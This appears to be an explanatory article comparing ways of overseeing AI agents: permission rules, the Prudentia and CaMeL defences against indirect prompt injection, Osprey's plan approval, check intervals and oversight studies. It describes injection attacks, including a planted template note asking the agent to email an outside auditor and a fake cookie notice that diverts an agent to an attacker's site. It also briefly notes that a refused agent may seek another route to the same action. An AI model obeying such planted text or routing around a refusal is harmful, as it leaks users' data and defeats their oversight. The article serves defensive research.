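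### Whether people write firm rules

The third group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model checked first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
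| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules worked as intended, but participants rarely wrote firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for 16. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Under the "ask" rules, the software prompted participants during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

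That approval rate is high partly because anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked, but this can't explain all of the difference. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 31 got a prompt about the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had been asked and refused, 54 percent would have approved, compared with 32 and 39 percent in the other groups. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already been careful.

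Participants did not risk their own money, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomizing. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable. Still, the result suggests a problem for products that let users write their own limits. A limit such as "Ask me before you email anyone" postpones the decision to a moment when the manager may be in a hurry, while "Never email anyone except these ten people" makes the decision in advance.

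Broad rules in everyday language have another weakness, which is that the system can misjudge which tools they cover. When Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools by their consequences, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

### Prudentia: rules about where data came from

The old note in the revenue template, with its request to send a copy to an outside auditor, requires a different kind of rule. Security researchers call this kind of attack *indirect prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that guards against such attacks by tracking where every piece of data came from.

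The software attaches one label to the data for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if the manager and all ten department heads may read the billing figures, but only the manager and the head of personnel may read payroll, only those two may read a table that combines billing and payroll data.

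A run works roughly as follows:

1. The software puts untrusted text, such as the contents of the template, into a variable. The planning model knows that the variable exists but can't see inside it.
2. If the agent needs a fact from the text, the planning model can send a question to a second model that has no tools. The answer also goes into a variable.
3. If that isn't enough, the planning model can open the variable. From then on, the software treats its decisions as influenced by untrusted text.
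4. Before any action with consequences, the software checks the labels. It allows the action if the decision came only from trusted data. It also allows a message if every recipient may read the contents. Otherwise it asks a person.

Earlier systems, including Fides, worked much like this, but their planning models didn't have the rules and often opened variables unnecessarily. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules and labels, and requires it to justify opening a variable. It can also prompt the user to *endorse* the text, which makes it trusted. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

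Kolluri and colleagues measured how often agents would have to ask for approval on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks together | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels to decide when to ask | 32.4 | 35.5% |
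| Fides, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The last figure for approvals is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia had a larger advantage over Fides, needing 19.2 approvals against 36.8, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent against 75.7). On WASP, a test in which attackers plant instructions on websites, the attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open the untrusted text.

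No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would approve them in every task the agent completed. Fewer requests should tire people less, but the tests don't show that people would read the remaining ones carefully. Endorsement also makes each answer matter more. If the manager endorses the whole template because she recognizes it, the note about the auditor becomes trusted too, and the agent may follow it without asking again.

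Prudentia would therefore stop an email to the auditor if the agent got the idea from text she hadn't endorsed. It wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from adding an eleventh recipient by mistake, because a decision based only on trusted data passes the check. The wrong quarter would pass for the same reason. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their design protects against attacks, while a model that misunderstands the task needs some other check.

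### A fixed program

CaMeL, a security design from 2025, settles the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that sees the user's request but none of the emails or web pages involved. The planning model writes a complete program, and separate software runs it. When the program needs something from an email, a second model, which can't add steps, reads the email and returns a value.

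A much simplified program for the revenue report might look like this:

```
report = total(query(billing, "1 February", "30 April"))
file = fill(template, report)
if looks_complete(file):
    send(file, ten_addresses)
else:
    stop()
```

The note in the template can't make the software send a message to the auditor, because the program contains only one "send" and its addresses are already fixed. A manager who read the program would also see the dates. If the dates were wrong, the software would still run the query with them.

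Untrusted text can still influence which part of the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes between selecting an existing branch, which outside data can do, and adding a new one, which it can't. Attackers can exploit that selection. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's program, like most programs for browsing, had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

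Writing the whole program in advance is also difficult when the agent works by looking at a screen, because the planning model has to account for pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected page layouts. CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and fewer than four branches for tasks with well-defined tools, while the researchers' version for work on a screen averaged 213 lines and 40 branches. About half of the steps in the longer programs were fallbacks that never ran. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieve when they can look at the screen before each action. Some smaller models performed up to 19 percent better with the fixed program.

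Few managers would read a 213-line program before approving it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) suggests sparing them some of the reading by having software check the program against stated requirements before it runs. If the program fails, the planning model has to repair it and submit it again. A requirement could be that no path through the program sends an email before the manager has seen the file. But some facts aren't available at that stage. For example, the software usually can't identify the guests of a calendar event before the program has opened it. CaMeLoT cautiously treats such values as untrusted, but they remain unknown until the run.

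### Osprey: a plan for a particle accelerator

Operators at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, use an agent built on a system that writes its whole plan first. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe the steps:

1. A language model turns the conversation into a defined task.
2. The system judges each available tool separately and keeps only the relevant ones.
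3. A planner writes all the steps, and specifies which earlier result each step uses.
4. If plan review is on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
5. The system carries out the steps. Anything that changes the accelerator's settings needs explicit approval.

In one case, an operator asked the agent to look up the smallest and largest gaps of the insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap, over the past three days. The agent then had to write a script to move the devices through that range and back while measuring the beam size. It had to find the right controls among more than 10,000 channels. According to Hellert and colleagues, an expert would typically need a couple of hours for such a task.

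The script's range comes from the first step, so an operator who approves the plan at launch can't know the numbers. She can check them when the system asks for approval to move the magnets. Similarly, the manager can approve the revenue report's query and recipients in the morning, but can see the refunds only in the finished figures.

Osprey doesn't always hold the agent to its first plan. Operators can switch plan review on and off with a short command, and after an error the system may try again or write a new plan. Hellert and colleagues don't say whether a new plan always goes back to the operator. They also report only case studies, with no count of how many bad steps operators caught or missed.

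### When the facts change

The main objection to any firm plan is that circumstances can change after approval. A program written before anyone knew about the late refunds would ignore them, and one that stops at anything unexpected might leave the department heads with no report. An agent that merely follows a text plan might have handled the refunds sensibly, so the firmer design can give a worse result.

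Re-approval is the usual reply, with the plan staying binding until something specific happens. How well this works depends on what brings the agent back:

| Trigger | When it would fire in the revenue run | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible action | Before the email | Work already wasted on the wrong quarter |
| A new tool, data source or recipient | If the agent tried to open payroll or add an address | Mistakes made with approved data and recipients |
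| An exceeded budget | If the agent ran far more queries than planned | Quick, cheap mistakes |
| A failed assumption | When the late refunds turned up | Assumptions that nobody had written down |

Ordinary software can detect a new recipient or an exceeded budget. It can usually recognize an irreversible action if someone has listed the tools that can perform one. A failed assumption is harder to detect, because either the agent has to notice it or the plan has to include a test for it, such as "stop if refunds after the end of the quarter exceed 1 percent of revenue". The manager could have written that test only if she had thought of refunds.

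*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that asking after an irreversible step only notifies the person and gives them no control. The confirmation prompt should also show the addresses and dates, in case the plan left them out.

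An agent loses less time waiting for a person if it does part of the task in the meantime. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests that agents should prefer drafts, trial runs and reversible deletions. The revenue agent could finish everything except the email and prepare one version with the refunds subtracted and one without. If the manager were in a meeting for an hour, the email would be late, but the agent would have no work to redo. This suits tasks whose only irreversible step comes at the end. An agent that has to cancel an old contract before it can sign a new one would still have to stop partway through and wait.

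### Checks at regular intervals

A product can also ask the person to check the agent's work at intervals, even when nothing unusual has happened. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. When the result was wrong, people typically went through the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimize the total expected time.

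A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes $c$ minutes, each action has a probability $p$ of going wrong, and each action takes $r$ minutes to redo. With a check after every $k$ actions, an error goes unnoticed for about $k/2$ actions on average. The cost per action is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{p\,k\,r}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{p\,r}}$$

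If a check takes two minutes, redoing an action takes one minute and the error rate is 1 percent, the best interval between checks is 20 actions. If the error rate is 0.1 percent, the best interval rises to about 63 actions.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks placed by the researchers' model cut the time per task by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. But the participants were present to answer the checks, and the experiment didn't compare the checks with approving a plan. Intervals chosen to save time also don't depend on what an action can do. In a 20-action revenue report, a check after every 20 actions would come just after the email had gone out.

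### When nobody answers

A request for re-approval needs a default action in case the operator is away. Osprey pauses, saves the state of the run and continues from there once the operator has decided. Pausing is safe for the email, but an overnight run that stops at ten in the evening will have done little by morning.

In scripted runs, Claude Code refuses actions that nobody can approve, while Gemini CLI approves the plan automatically. After a refusal, the agent can carry on with other work, but it may also look for another way to do the same thing.

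OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, can require the user to be present. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, needs active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Under the supervision requirement, the manager couldn't leave for her meeting while the agent worked in her inbox.

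A product could also let the agent proceed if nobody objects within, say, ten minutes. That would be reasonable for choosing between bar and line charts, but for the email it would treat the manager's absence as consent. A single default for all requests is therefore a poor fit for most runs. The manager would want the agent to choose the chart itself, treat silence about payroll as a refusal, and wait for her before sending anything.

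### Plan approval compared with other oversight

Few experiments have compared approving a plan with other ways of supervising an agent. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed.

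This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, whose participants mostly overlooked the flaws in a plan, so editing it helped little. A plan can still keep an agent out of trouble even if the person who approved it is no better at noticing problems when they arise. For the revenue report, this supports both approving the plan and, before the agent sends the email, showing a prompt that makes the risk obvious.

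The evidence from Magentic-UI is encouraging but combines the effects of several kinds of help. Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on 162 research questions. It answered 30.3 percent correctly when working alone and 51.9 percent when working with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help during the run, and supply the answer if the agent gave none. The agent asked for help during the run in only 10 percent of tasks, but the user supplied the answer in 18 percent. Those answers alone could account for much of the improvement, so the test doesn't show how much reviewing the plan helped. The simulated user may also have given away the answer in some tasks.

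The researchers also watched 12 people use the system. Participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Four said the system followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't adopted their changes. Participants wanted prompts before payments, emails and subscriptions. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes a design that matches this, with prompts before potentially irreversible actions. Half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new version of a plan after requesting a change.

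Participants didn't always act on the problems they recognized. One saw that the agent was taking an aquarium's ticket prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that users' standards for a correct result were subjective and changed over time. A user whose standards have changed since launch may no longer want the result that the approved plan describes, even if the software strictly enforces it.
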